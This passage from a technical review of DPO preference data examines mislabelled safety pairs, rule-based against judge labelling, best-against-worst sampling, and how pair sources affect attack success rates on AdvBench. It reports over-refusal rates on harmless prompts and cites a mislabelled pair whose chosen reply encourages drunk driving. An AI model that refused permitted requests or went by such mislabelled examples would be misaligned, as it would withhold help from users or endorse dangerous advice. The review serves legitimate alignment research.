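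For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed the model Qwen3.5-9B the conversation and both responses, with the responses in random order, and recorded the log-probability it gave to the rater's choice. They then repeated this 15 times, each time putting one of the similar pairs and its label first. If adding the similar pairs makes the model give the rater's choice a much lower probability, that choice probably conflicts with how raters judged similar cases.

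Song and colleagues averaged the 15 changes, standardised the result against the neighbours' scores, and flagged the 8,500 pairs with the most extreme scores in either direction. They matched each flagged pair with the neighbour that had most lowered the probability of the flagged pair's label. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check whether at least one of the two labels was plainly wrong.

In one pair from their parallel audit of the test data, a user who has been drinking asks whether it is all right to drive. The chosen reply suggests trying it out, while the rejected one advises against driving and offers to call a taxi. Gemini judged this label to be wrong. Both replies are fluent but they differ sharply in values, so training on this pair with DPO would push the model towards the worse advice. In the neighbouring pair, a user wants help cheating their way out of a drunk-driving charge,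 and the chosen reply refuses.

Gemini returned a verdict on 8,485 matches in the training data and confirmed a contradiction in 3,516 (41 per cent). In 500 of these, both labels were wrong. After removing duplicates, Song and colleagues had 3,873 flawed pairs, or 2.4 per cent of all 160,800. They ran Gemini only on the flagged pairs and their neighbours, so 2.4 per cent isn't an error rate for the whole dataset.

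The 41 per cent is only about nine points above the baseline. When Song and colleagues drew 350 pairs at random and matched each with its most contradictory neighbour, Gemini found a contradiction in 32 per cent of the matches. The flagging was better at finding the pair at fault. Gemini judged the flagged pair to be at fault in 32.4 per cent of the 8,485 matches, compared with 14.9 per cent for 1,490 random pairs. If the 14.9 per cent rate held throughout the training data, about 24,000 pairs would have a wrong label by Gemini's standard.

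Gemini confirmed 191 errors in the test data, but other judges disagreed with many of them. Only 118 remained when Song and colleagues required two of three language models to agree, and 38 when they required all three. The judges also had instructions to put harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas many of the raters had picked the more helpful reply. Some of the "errors" may therefore be disagreements about policy.

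### Why filters that score one pair at a time miss them

A simpler filter would ignore the neighbours and flag any pair whose label the model gives a low probability. Song and colleagues report that this filter missed 965 of 968 pairs with strongly negative scores, and that a filter on the difference between the two responses missed 961. The labels of these pairs look ordinary on their own, with an average log-probability of about −1.8, close to the average for the dataset. After the model is shown a neighbour, the average falls to −3.27.

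This failure is partly a result of how the pairs were selected. The score subtracts the label's probability without examples, so a label that is improbable from the start tends to get a strongly positive score instead of a negative one. A single-pair filter can find many of the pairs with such labels. The 99 per cent miss rate therefore applies only to pairs at the negative end, not to all 3,873 flawed pairs.

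The flawed pairs include chosen responses that assist with something illegal, invent facts or insult the user. Some chosen responses stop mid-sentence or repeat themselves in a loop. Song and colleagues don't count the errors of each type, so it's unclear how many concern values.

Wrong labels seem to do limited damage when they are a minority. In a DPO run on the full training set, the flawed pairs ended with an average implicit margin of −0.22, compared with +0.72 for a clean sample. Training had on average shifted the model towards the rejected responses in the flawed pairs, presumably because it learned more from the many similar pairs with the opposite label. Repairing the flawed pairs and training again raised agreement with the test labels only from 68.45 to 68.96 per cent. Agreement measures how well the model ranks responses, so it can't establish whether the model's own answers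 became safer.

### The same responses under different labels

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) tests how much depends on the labelling procedure. Its method stores each step that leads to a label. Llama-3.3-70B notes the prompt's topic and answers nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prompt asks for a specific method and whether the response refuses. Eight fixed rules turn these notes into one of five verdicts on each response, which are, from best to worst, helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the better verdict becomes the chosen one.

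For example, a refusal is labeled justified if the topic is sensitive and the user asks for a method, and unjustified if the topic is harmless. A substantive answer in the first case is labeled harmful. Anyone who disagrees with a label can find the step that produced it.

Lyu and Rahmani kept the responses and the rules the same but changed how Llama described each prompt. In an earlier version, Llama had read the prompt together with each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs it described the same prompt differently for the two responses. In the new version, it read the prompt once, without a response. This reversed 65 of the 465 labels used for training. Lyu and Rahmani then trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO five times on each set of labels.

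The model trained on the new labels refused 40.8 per cent of 1,319 harmless prompts that look unsafe, about 3 percentage points less than the model trained on the old labels. The two models' refusal rates on 655 toxic prompts didn't differ detectably.

The gap was larger when Lyu and Rahmani replaced the rules with a direct verdict from the same Llama model, which was given a verbal description of each rule. This judge reversed 93 labels on 443 pairs. Gemma then refused 45.6 per cent of the harmless prompts, compared with 40.5 per cent under the rules. There was again no detectable difference in refusals of toxic prompts.

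The count of safe-against-unsafe pairs can also change about tenfold when the same responses are labeled by the judge instead of the rules. The rules labeled 84 of the 443 pairs as a justified refusal against harmful compliance, while the judge labeled only 8 that way. The judge labeled 295 pairs as a helpful answer against a justified refusal, so by its labels both responses in those pairs were acceptable.

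The judge preferred a justified refusal in only 11 pairs, so its labels should have discouraged refusing more than the rules did. Yet the model trained on its labels refused harmless prompts about as often as the untrained model. The verdict counts don't explain this and are evidently a poor guide to what a model will learn.

These results don't show which labels are right. Llama labeled 43 of 182 prompts as asking for step-by-step instructions when a panel of six people disagreed. Such errors rarely change a prompt's final label, since switching the answer from yes to no reversed only 2 of the 109 labels it applied to. A bigger limitation is that the refusal counts come from matching phrases in the first 400 characters of each response, so they measure how often a model refuses but not whether its other answers are safe.

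### How many clear pairs are available

Even a small number of these pairs can change a model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues used about 7,400 of their filtered pairs to train three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards had been removed. Ordinary DPO cut the average rate of harmful responses on three safety benchmarks from 85 to 23.5 per cent. Presenting the pairs in order of difficulty and updating the reference model between stages cut it to 9.9 per cent, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 1 to 3 points lower than with ordinary DPO. Kumar and colleagues didn't train on the unfiltered pairs, so we can't tell from their results how much the filtering helped.

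Developers can make more pairs by recombining existing answers. Kumar and colleagues took BeaverTails, a related dataset with several safe and unsafe answers per prompt, and matched each safe answer with each unsafe one, up to 50 pairs per prompt. This gave them 45,175 pairs from 4,617 prompts.

After ordinary DPO on this larger set, the Llama model still gave harmful responses 72 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent after training on the smaller set. Kumar and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the worse result, and the repeated prompts may also have contributed. Each result on BeaverTails comes from a single run.

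The filtered pairs cover a narrow range of values. About three quarters of the prompts concern illegal activity, hate and violence, physical harm or privacy, while political campaigning accounts for 1.7 per cent. In most pairs, one answer assists with a harmful request and the other declines. A well-argued answer for stopping immigration and a well-argued answer against it would both count as safe, so a filter that keeps only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer would discard them.

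## Training on the best and worst of many samples

Developers can also create wide gaps deliberately by sampling many responses to each prompt from the model they are training, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Both responses come from the same model, so the gap can't come from the difference between a strong model and a weak one, as it probably does in UltraFeedback. An extra sample can raise the top score or lower the bottom one, but it can't narrow the gap, so more sampling produces wider reward margins. If wider margins were always better, more sampling would also produce better models.

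### More samples, lower scores

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested this on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and the base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B after SFT. They took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, sampled up to 400 new responses to each, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. They then trained each model on the resulting pairs with DPO and measured its AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

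Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 23.75 per cent. Training on the best and worst of 5 samples raised it to 45.23 per cent, and using 20 samples raised it to 46.88. With 60 samples the win rate was lower, at 42.98, and with 400 it was 42.01. As the number of samples grew, results for the Llama base model fluctuated, those for the Mistral base model declined, and those for Mistral-Instruct improved slightly before declining.

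To find out which responses caused this, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the reward scores for each prompt. They then picked seven responses: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean and to 1 and 2 SD above and below it. They trained four models separately on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, using 200 samples per prompt, which gave 84 trained models. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from a repeat of 11 of these combinations with 400 samples per prompt. The margins are based on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution, which would put the best and worst of 400 samples about 3 SD from the mean.

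| Rejected response | Win rate with the best response as chosen | Margin | Win rate with a response 2 SD above the mean as chosen | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above the mean | 28.42 | 1 SD | – | – |
| 1 SD above the mean | 42.32 | 2 SD | 35.15 | 1 SD |
| At the mean | 48.21 | 3 SD | 46.79 | 2 SD |
| 1 SD below the mean | 48.27 | 4 SD | 48.41 | 3 SD |
| 2 SD below the mean | 49.09 | 5 SD | 50.71 | 4 SD |
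| Worst of 400 | 42.01 | 6 SD | 39.35 | 5 SD |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should be 2 SD below the mean, but the evidence for that exact position is weak. When the best response was the chosen one, rejecting a response at the mean, 1 SD below it or 2 SD below it gave win rates within a point of one another. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 48 per cent has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. The results do clearly show that very narrow pairs and pairs with the worst sample as the rejected response both work badly.

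The recipe that Xiao and colleagues recommend also suggests that the exact position of the rejected sample matters little. It pairs the best of all the samples with the worst of five random ones, which they describe as a stand-in for 2 SD below the mean. Under a normal distribution, the worst of five is on average only 1.2 SD below the mean. The recipe still worked, with win rates rising as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at the end.

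Using the worst sample as the rejected response does less damage on Arena-Hard, another benchmark judged by a language model. The model trained on the best and worst of 400 samples won 34.5 per cent of comparisons, against 37.3 per cent when the rejected response was 2 SD below the mean.

### Wide margins alone don't explain the drop

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Their argument begins with the expected best and worst of n normally distributed scores, which lie roughly √(2 log n) SD above and below the mean. The margin between them therefore keeps growing with n. They put this margin into the term

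log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. As the margin grows, this term flattens out near zero. They argue that this weakens the learning signal, and that training then fits statistical outliers instead of improvements that generalise.

However, r here stands for ArmoRM's scores, while the DPO loss contains implicit rewards, which start at 0 for every pair. Even with ArmoRM's scores in the formula, the term would probably be far from flat. A margin of 0.4, ten times the largest average margin that Huang and Goyal report for ArmoRM, would give a predicted probability of only 0.6.

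The best and worst of 400 samples are presumably easy to tell apart, so the implicit margin may widen quickly and lower the weight factor before the model has learned much. The training loss is consistent with this explanation. Six datasets all used the best response as the chosen one, and training reached the lowest loss on the dataset that used the worst response as the rejected one. The loss hardly fell when the rejected response was 2 SD above the mean.

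A low training loss isn't evidence of overfitting, though, because easy pairs produce a low loss even in a model that generalises well. The model was also trained on each pair only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. Measuring the loss on best-against-worst pairs for new prompts would test for overfitting directly. If that loss were just as low, the model would have learned a general rule for separating such responses, and the problem would be that the rule doesn't improve its answers much.

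The table contains stronger evidence that the width of the margin isn't to blame. If the distribution is normal, pairing the best response with one 2 SD below the mean gives the same margin, about 5 SD, as pairing a response 2 SD above the mean with the worst. The first pairing had a win rate of 49.09 and the second 39.35. With the worst response as rejected, narrowing the margin by replacing the best response with one 2 SD above the mean lowered the win rate from 42.01 to 39.35. In these results the harm comes from using the worst response, whereas if the margin were the cause, using the best response would be just as harmful.

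### What the worst samples might contain

Under a normal distribution, the worst of 200 samples lies about 2.7 SD below the mean, only 0.7 SD below the position that Xiao and colleagues recommend for the rejected response. Yet in their runs with 200 samples and the best response as chosen, replacing the rejected response at 2 SD below the mean with the worst sample lowered the win rate from 48.12 to 43.11. In the runs with 400 samples, moving the rejected response from the mean to 2 SD below it had made almost no difference. A drop this sudden suggests that the worst samples differ in kind from merely poor ones, or that the lower tail is longer than a normal distribution allows.

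Xiao and colleagues show the score distributions for two randomly chosen prompts, which is too few to reveal a rare kind of failure. They also say that reward scores are often skewed or clustered, which fits poorly with their assumption of normality. When they used rejected responses 3 and 4 SD below the mean, they got win rates of 44.10 and 43.61, close to the result for the worst sample. But if scores are normal, only about 24 per cent of prompts would have a response more than 3 SD below the mean among 200 samples. For all the others, the response closest to 3 SD below the mean is the worst one, so the training sets would have been largely the same as the one built from the worst samples.

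An invented example shows how much a long tail could matter. Suppose one response in 100 fails badly and scores 8 SD below the average of the ordinary ones. The chance that the worst sample is one of these failures is then 5 per cent with 5 samples, 18 per cent with 20, 45 per cent with 60 and 98 per cent with 400. The response 2 SD below the overall mean would still be an ordinary one. The worst response in best-against-worst pairs would therefore have become a failed one at about the number of samples where the win rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct began to fall.

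The failures in this example could be garbled or cut-off text, but they could also be refusals or answers in the wrong language, and some could be good responses that ArmoRM misjudged. The correct reply in the *Zulu Dawn* pair also got a much lower reward score than a wrong one, and taking the lowest of 400 scores tends to select a reward model's largest errors. Xiao and colleagues don't describe the content of their worst samples, so we can't conclude from their experiment that the rejected responses lacked surface competence. Reading a few hundred of them would help settle this. Rescoring them with a second reward model would be quicker and would at least expose the misjudged ones.

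Worked solutions to mathematics problems give a rough idea of how often sampled text breaks down. In *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, Lu, Zhu and Yu (2026) started with about 600,000 solutions by a 7-billion-parameter model and discarded about 80,000 (13 per cent) as empty, truncated or nonsensical. If failures were spread evenly over the problems, five solutions to the same problem would include at least one broken solution about half the time. Long worked solutions probably run into length limits more often than chat responses do, so the rate for Xiao and colleagues' samples may be much lower.

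Lu and colleagues then scored the remaining solutions with an automatic checker that compares each one with a reference solution. It checks for six kinds of fault: irrelevant content, missing or redundant steps, steps in the wrong order, contradictions, errors in formulas or arithmetic, and a wrong final answer. A weighted sum of all six gives a "wrongness" score, and a second sum, leaving out the arithmetic and the final answer, gives an "absurdity" score. They removed about 140,000 solutions that were correct and almost faultless, which left 380,000. They discarded another 100,000 as completely off track, with wrongness above 0.9 and absurdity above 0.8.

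From the rest, they built about 10,000 pairs in which the rejected solution had a wrongness between 0.3 and 0.7 and a clear flaw in its structure or logic. In one pair, John buys four notebooks at $3 each with a 10 per cent discount and pays with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly calculates the discounted price as $10.80, but then subtracts the original price of $12 from $20 and gives the change as $8 instead of $9.20.

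Lu and colleagues compared these pairs with random pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, using three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models trained on the selected pairs scored 1.6 to 3 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2.4 to 3 points higher on the harder MATH benchmark. Training on random pairs made all three models slightly worse on MATH.

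In the same comparison, Lu and colleagues also selected for near misses and gave some pairs more weight in the loss, so dropping the off-track solutions could account for all, some or none of the gain. They attribute the worse results on MATH to noisy labels, since a solution can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, or a wrong one through a slip in otherwise sound reasoning.

### Pushing down unlikely text

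The worst samples could do harm even if their content isn't unusual. DPO makes rejected responses less likely, and doing this to a response that was already very unlikely may bring little benefit and some harm.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical argument for this in *3D-Properties*. Let π⁺ and π⁻ be the model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The DPO loss depends on their ratio, and it is π⁺/π⁻ times as sensitive to a small change in π⁻ as to the same change in π⁺. If π⁺ is 0.3 and π⁻ is 0.003, the loss is 100 times as sensitive to π⁻. Yan and colleagues infer that training increasingly consists of suppressing rejected responses, and that the removed probability moves to responses that appear in no pair.

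Yan and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny network that has 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four of the responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the training data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, but later in training their probability fell too, and the two unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started with a probability of 0.12, which imitates on-policy data, and the best response then peaked at about 0.6. They also started the rejected responses at 0.02, to imitate responses from another source, and concluded that unlikely rejected responses make the problem start sooner.

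However, the ratio of sensitivities overstates the asymmetry, because it compares the effects of equal changes in probability, whereas training changes the model's parameters. In the formula for a DPO step, the log-probabilities of the two responses have the same weight, β · w. If a model had a separate adjustable score for each response, a DPO step would raise the chosen response's score, lower the rejected one's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the chosen response would always become more likely. In a real language model, it can become less likely because responses share parameters, so suppressing one also suppresses others with similar wording. Yan and colleagues also use this sharing to explain why the chosen response's probability falls.

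*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that the DPO loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely. In its example, a reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training cuts these to 0.2 and 0.0001, the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a thousandth as likely, so the implicit margin grows by β · (log 1000 − log 2), or about 6.2β, and the loss falls. The total probability of all other responses rises from 0.5 to about 0.8, and the pair gives the model no information about their quality.

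When Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the probabilities of both responses also fell, and the rejected response's probability fell faster. They trained under extreme conditions, making 100 passes over 1 per cent of UltraFeedback with a learning rate more than 100 times the one Xiao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Their remedy, bounded DPO, limits how much the model can gain by making the rejected response less likely. In the loss, it replaces the model's probability for that response with a mixture of that probability and the reference model's. With equal parts of each, the mixture can never fall below half the reference model's value, so suppressing the rejected response can widen the margin by at most β · log 2, or about 0.7β. Widening it further requires making the chosen response more likely. Trained on UltraFeedback, the small Qwen model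 scored 27.15 on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, with bounded DPO and 25.25 with ordinary DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.28 with bounded DPO and 72.73 with ordinary DPO. Each result comes from a single run.

These gains are modest, and other evidence casts doubt on whether a falling probability for the chosen response does much harm. Pang and colleagues tried two older remedies on Llama-3-8B. One adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, and the other penalises the model if that response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Ordinary DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.37 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.25 and 4.53 for the remedies. (These win rates are all low compared with those of Xiao and colleagues, who started from stronger models in the runs described above. The judges may also differ in strictness.) Cho and colleagues got mixed results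 with the same two remedies. On IFEval, both did slightly better than DPO on the small model, and one did slightly worse on the larger model. On GSM8K, the small model scored slightly lower with the added SFT loss than with ordinary DPO.

Applying this explanation to best-against-worst pairs also assumes that the lowest-scoring samples are unusually improbable, which a reward score doesn't establish. The model produced these responses itself, and almost any long response has a tiny probability. The type of response may be improbable, though, such as a failure that appears once in several hundred samples. The experiment's settings would at least have allowed strong suppression. Xiao and colleagues used a β of 0.01 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the log-probabilities of the two responses had to move apart by 100 before the weight factor fell from 0.5 to 0.27.

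Training the same model with bounded DPO on the best and worst of 400 samples would test whether suppression causes the drop. If it does, most of the 7-point difference between these pairs and those with a rejected response 2 SD below the mean should disappear. If the difference remains, the content of the worst samples or reward model errors would be a more likely cause.

### Other tests of gap size

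*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures the gap between two responses as the number of constraints on which they differ. Each prompt contains several constraints, such as a maximum length, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response obeyed each one. The method then reverses any constraint that the chosen response breaks, for example by changing "fewer than 200 words" to "at least 200 words", so that the chosen response satisfies every constraint.

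They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on three sets of 5,000 pairs, with gaps of 1, 2, and 3 or more. On SysBench, which tests whether a model keeps to its instructions over a conversation, the three models obeyed 80.9, 82.9 and 83.2 per cent of constraints, respectively. They obeyed every constraint on 67.7, 70.3 and 69.9 per cent of requests. Gaps of 3 or more therefore gave better results than gaps of 1 and about the same results as gaps of 2. On a second benchmark, Multi-IF, the model trained on gaps of 3 or more scored 1 to 1.5 points higher than the model trained on gaps of 2.

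Huang, Lin and colleagues attribute the advantage of wide gaps to mistakes by the judge. If one recorded difference in ten is false, a pair with a gap of 1 has a 10 per cent chance of containing no real difference of the recorded kind. With a gap of 3, most of the recorded differences are false in only about 3 per cent of pairs, if the mistakes are independent. Such mistakes would also explain why widening the gap from 1 to 2 helped more on SysBench than widening it beyond 2. Even in the widest group, the rejected responses were not especially extreme, because each pair came from only five samples.

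Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) found in *TPO* that moderately bad rejected solutions worked best for training on mathematics. They trained Qwen2-7B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, varying how bad the incorrect ones were. ChatGPT scored every solution from −100 to 100, using a correct solution as a reference. The four groups of rejected solutions had mean scores of 7.4, 56.3, 75.4 and 86.4. On two sets of word problems, ASDiv and GSM-Plus, models trained with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups did worse than those trained with the middle groups. Liao and colleagues suggest that very bad solutions differ too much from the correct one to be instructive, and that very good ones differ too little for DPO to pick up the difference.

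The groups overlap heavily, which makes the comparison less clean. Scores in the lowest group have a standard deviation of 67.7, so it must contain many solutions that ChatGPT rated highly as well as some that it rated as terrible. Some of the supposedly incorrect solutions in the highest group may have been correct, since they averaged 86.4 even though ChatGPT was told to use very strict standards and to give lower scores for wrong final answers. If so, training on them would have taught the model to avoid good solutions.

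Pang and colleagues, who got the best of their three models by training on the widest band of UltraFeedback pairs, also looked for a use for the narrow pairs. Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the pairs from widest to narrowest, leaving out the 7,387 narrowest, and then applies SFT to the chosen responses from those. Compared with ordinary DPO, MixDPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.37 to 14.42 for Llama-3-8B and from 5.14 to 7.67 for Mistral-7B.

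The improvement depends on the benchmark and on the threshold for using SFT. On Arena-Hard, the Llama model had a lower win rate with MixDPO (16.6) than with ordinary DPO (20.4). The AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 6.48 when the threshold was moved so that SFT covered all pairs with a rating gap below 1, and to 3.80 when SFT covered the half of the dataset with the smallest gaps.

Pang and colleagues also swapped the narrowest tenth of the pairs with the next-narrowest tenth, to imitate errors in the ratings. This cut the win rate to 8.72, below that of ordinary DPO. Both groups have small gaps, so if the size of the gap determines whether a pair is suitable for SFT, it is hard to see why this swap should matter so much.

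### Why the results differ

The results for narrow pairs mostly agree. The narrowest group did worse than a wider one in the experiments of Xiao, Pang, Liao and Huang, Lin and their colleagues, and in *AIR*. Label noise is a plausible shared cause, because a small error by a judge or reward model can reverse the preference in a narrow pair but not in a wide one. The model also has less to learn from preferring one of two responses that are almost equally good.

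The studies disagree about wide gaps, partly because "wide" covers very different selections. The widest of three bands in UltraFeedback contains thousands of pairs from a dataset with four responses per prompt. The worst of 400 samples is a far more extreme choice. Both findings could hold for the same model if results improve with the gap over most of its range and decline only at the far end. *AIR* fits this explanation less easily, since its widest group consisted of all pairs with a rating difference of at least 4 and still came last.

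What a wide score gap means also depends on where the responses came from. In UltraFeedback, it can mean that a weak model wrote a fluent but false answer, as in the printed pair about hyenas. With on-policy sampling, the same model wrote both responses, so a very low score is more likely to reflect a rare breakdown or a mistake by the reward model. Both become more common among the rejected responses when the worst is picked from more samples.

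In mathematics, a preference label can be certain even when the gap between two solutions is narrow. The two solutions to the notebook problem share most of their steps, but only one gives the right change, and a program can check this. They differ mainly in a single subtraction, so a DPO update has a fairly specific error to work on. An off-track solution differs from the correct one almost everywhere, so a model can learn to tell them apart without learning to subtract the right price. Two chat responses with nearly equal ratings usually have neither a checkable answer nor one identifiable mistake, which may be why near misses helped in Lu and colleagues' work while narrow pairs did badly in UltraFeedback.

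## Pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own

To avoid the expense of scoring hundreds of samples per prompt, developers can use a stronger model's answer as the chosen response and the trained model's own answer as the rejected one, assuming the stronger model did better. Intel's orca_dpo_pairs dataset similarly pairs GPT-4's answers with those of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and one method for training a model's character pairs a teacher's answers with a student's. When nobody scores the responses, the gap in quality is a guess based on which model wrote each one, not a rating gap or a reward margin.

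Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how such pairs affect safety in *More is Less*. They took six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and gave each the same SFT on examples from UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained each model with DPO on 10,000 pairs, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the source of the responses.

In three of their recipes, the rejected response is the model's own, and the chosen one comes from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset. In three others, a reward model picks the best and worst responses from a pool. The pool contains either the model's own samples, responses from all six small models, or responses from those six plus GPT-4o and four larger models. The last recipe uses the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

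### Similar benchmark scores, very different safety

Wang and colleagues used prompts from UltraFeedback to compare general abilities. Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 0.56 and 0.58 on five benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, whichever recipe they used. For each of the other five models, the average also varied by no more than 0.02 between recipes.

Some individual scores changed more than these averages. Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 0.47 on MMLU after training on the original pairs and 0.37 with GPT-4o's answers as the chosen responses, but its TruthfulQA score rose from 0.39 to 0.50, so the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

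For the safety experiments, they trained the models separately on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4o scored each response from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful) under Meta's usage policy. Only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks, so lower is safer.

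| Chosen and rejected responses | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer, own answer | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Larger model's answer, own answer | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Dataset's chosen answer, own answer | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 |
| Best and worst from six small models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 |
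| Best and worst from eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 |
| Best and worst of own samples | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 |

With 100 requests, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. But on every model, each of the three recipes that automatically reject the model's own answer gave a higher rate than any of the other four. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts from HH-RLHF.

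A response can score 5 without giving usable help. One response that did so described what a requested hacking script would do but contained no code. The test therefore measures willingness to comply more than the resulting harm, so it is more relevant to values than to ability.

The finding that a model's own samples produce the safest model depends on GPT-4o's scores. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the response lacks standard refusal phrases. On that measure, the average attack success rate over the six models is 54 per cent with the model's own samples and 36 per cent with the pool of eleven models. The three recipes with automatic rejection still have the highest rates, at 77 to 86 per cent, but the human-labelled pairs are close to them at 74. The results also don't include scores from before DPO, so it's unclear whether pairs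 with GPT-4o made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

### Why a rapid fall in the loss suggests a shortcut

When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen responses, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps and stayed there. The loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high when the pairs came from the model's own ranked samples. Wang and colleagues interpret the rapid fall as a sign that the model had found a surface cue that separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

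Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and its weight factor shrinks along with the loss (w = 1 − e^(−loss)). Training went through the data three times, but pairs with a loss near zero could hardly change the model further.

After a few steps the model had seen only a small part of the data, so it couldn't have memorised the remaining pairs. It must have picked up something that distinguished GPT-4o's answers from its own across many prompts. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, explain why this can happen so early. They describe each response by a list of features and assume that the model's preference between two responses depends on a weighted sum of those features. At the start of DPO, each weight moves in proportion to

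(β/2) · (average feature value in chosen responses − average in rejected responses)

The formula treats a useful feature and a surface cue alike. Suppose GPT-4o refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and the model being trained refuses 60 per cent. Suppose also that 90 per cent of GPT-4o's answers end with a particular polite phrase, compared with 10 per cent of the model's own. The average differences are 0.35 for refusing and 0.8 for the phrase, so the first training step changes the weight on the phrase more than twice as much as the weight on refusing. Under the same simplified model, Moya and colleagues show that collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove the reliance on such a cue.

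However, a low loss doesn't show which feature the model learned. If GPT-4o always refused and the model always complied, learning to refuse would produce the same steep loss curve. The evidence for a shortcut is the combination of low training loss and poor safety results. The model may also have learned to avoid its own phrasing without adopting GPT-4o's, since Cho and colleagues found that lowering the rejected response's probability is enough to minimize the loss.

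### The linear-separability test

Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each dataset to find out how easily the chosen responses could be recognised. The classifier takes a list of numbers describing each response, multiplies each number by a weight, and uses the sum to predict a label, 1 for chosen or 0 for rejected. Training adjusts the weights to make the predictions match the labels.

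The classifier scores one response at a time, so it can tell chosen responses from rejected ones only if the chosen ones have something in common across prompts. For pairs that matched a GPT-4o answer with the model's own, the classifier's scores clustered near 1 for chosen responses and near 0 for rejected ones, with almost no overlap. The scores overlapped much more when both responses were ranked samples from the model itself.

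Wang and colleagues then compared the classifier's loss, which is low when the responses are easy to separate, with the attack success rate for all six models and every recipe. Attacks succeeded often when the responses were very easy to separate, least often when separation was moderately hard, and more often again when it was hardest. They suggest that very easy separation makes shortcuts more likely, while pairs that are very hard to separate contain little information about safety or have contradictory labels.

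This curve is weak evidence for an ideal level of separability. The points come from seven recipes that also differ in where the responses came from and whether anyone ranked them. If one recipe works best for another reason and happens to have moderate separability, the plot would look the same. Varying separability within a single recipe would be a better test.

Easy separation also doesn't prove that the difference is superficial. A perfect safety dataset, with a clear refusal against a harmful answer in every pair, would be easy to separate too. Wang and colleagues don't say which features the classifier used, so its success can't be traced to style or to content. The classifier could be tested on pairs whose chosen answers come from a different strong model. If a classifier trained on GPT-4o's answers did no better than chance on another model's refusals, it would have learned GPT-4o's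 style. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses this kind of check for reward models, training them on pairs written by DeepSeek V4 Pro and testing them on pairs written by Claude Opus 4.8.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cue directly by comparing the dataset's chosen answers with the model's own. The model's answers to the safety prompts were longer on average, and some contained stray formatting, such as leftover template markers and speaker labels. They also differed from the chosen answers in how closely they addressed the prompt. The worry about high-contrast pairs comes from defects like these.

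Removing the differences didn't help. The attack success rate was 51 per cent originally, 49 after matching average lengths, 60 after cleaning up the formatting, and 53 after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. None of these changes is clearly larger than chance, so neither broken formatting nor irrelevant answers alone explains the poor safety results. But each control removes only one cue, so a model could have switched to another, and matching average lengths still leaves length differences within individual pairs.

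### Two other explanations

GPT-4o's answers are also less like what the trained model would write itself. DPO adjusts the probabilities of text the model produces when both responses are its own. If the chosen response comes from elsewhere, the model may learn to rank it higher without ever writing anything like it. In addition to their explanation about surface cues, Wang and colleagues suggest that similarity to the model's own output matters for safety.

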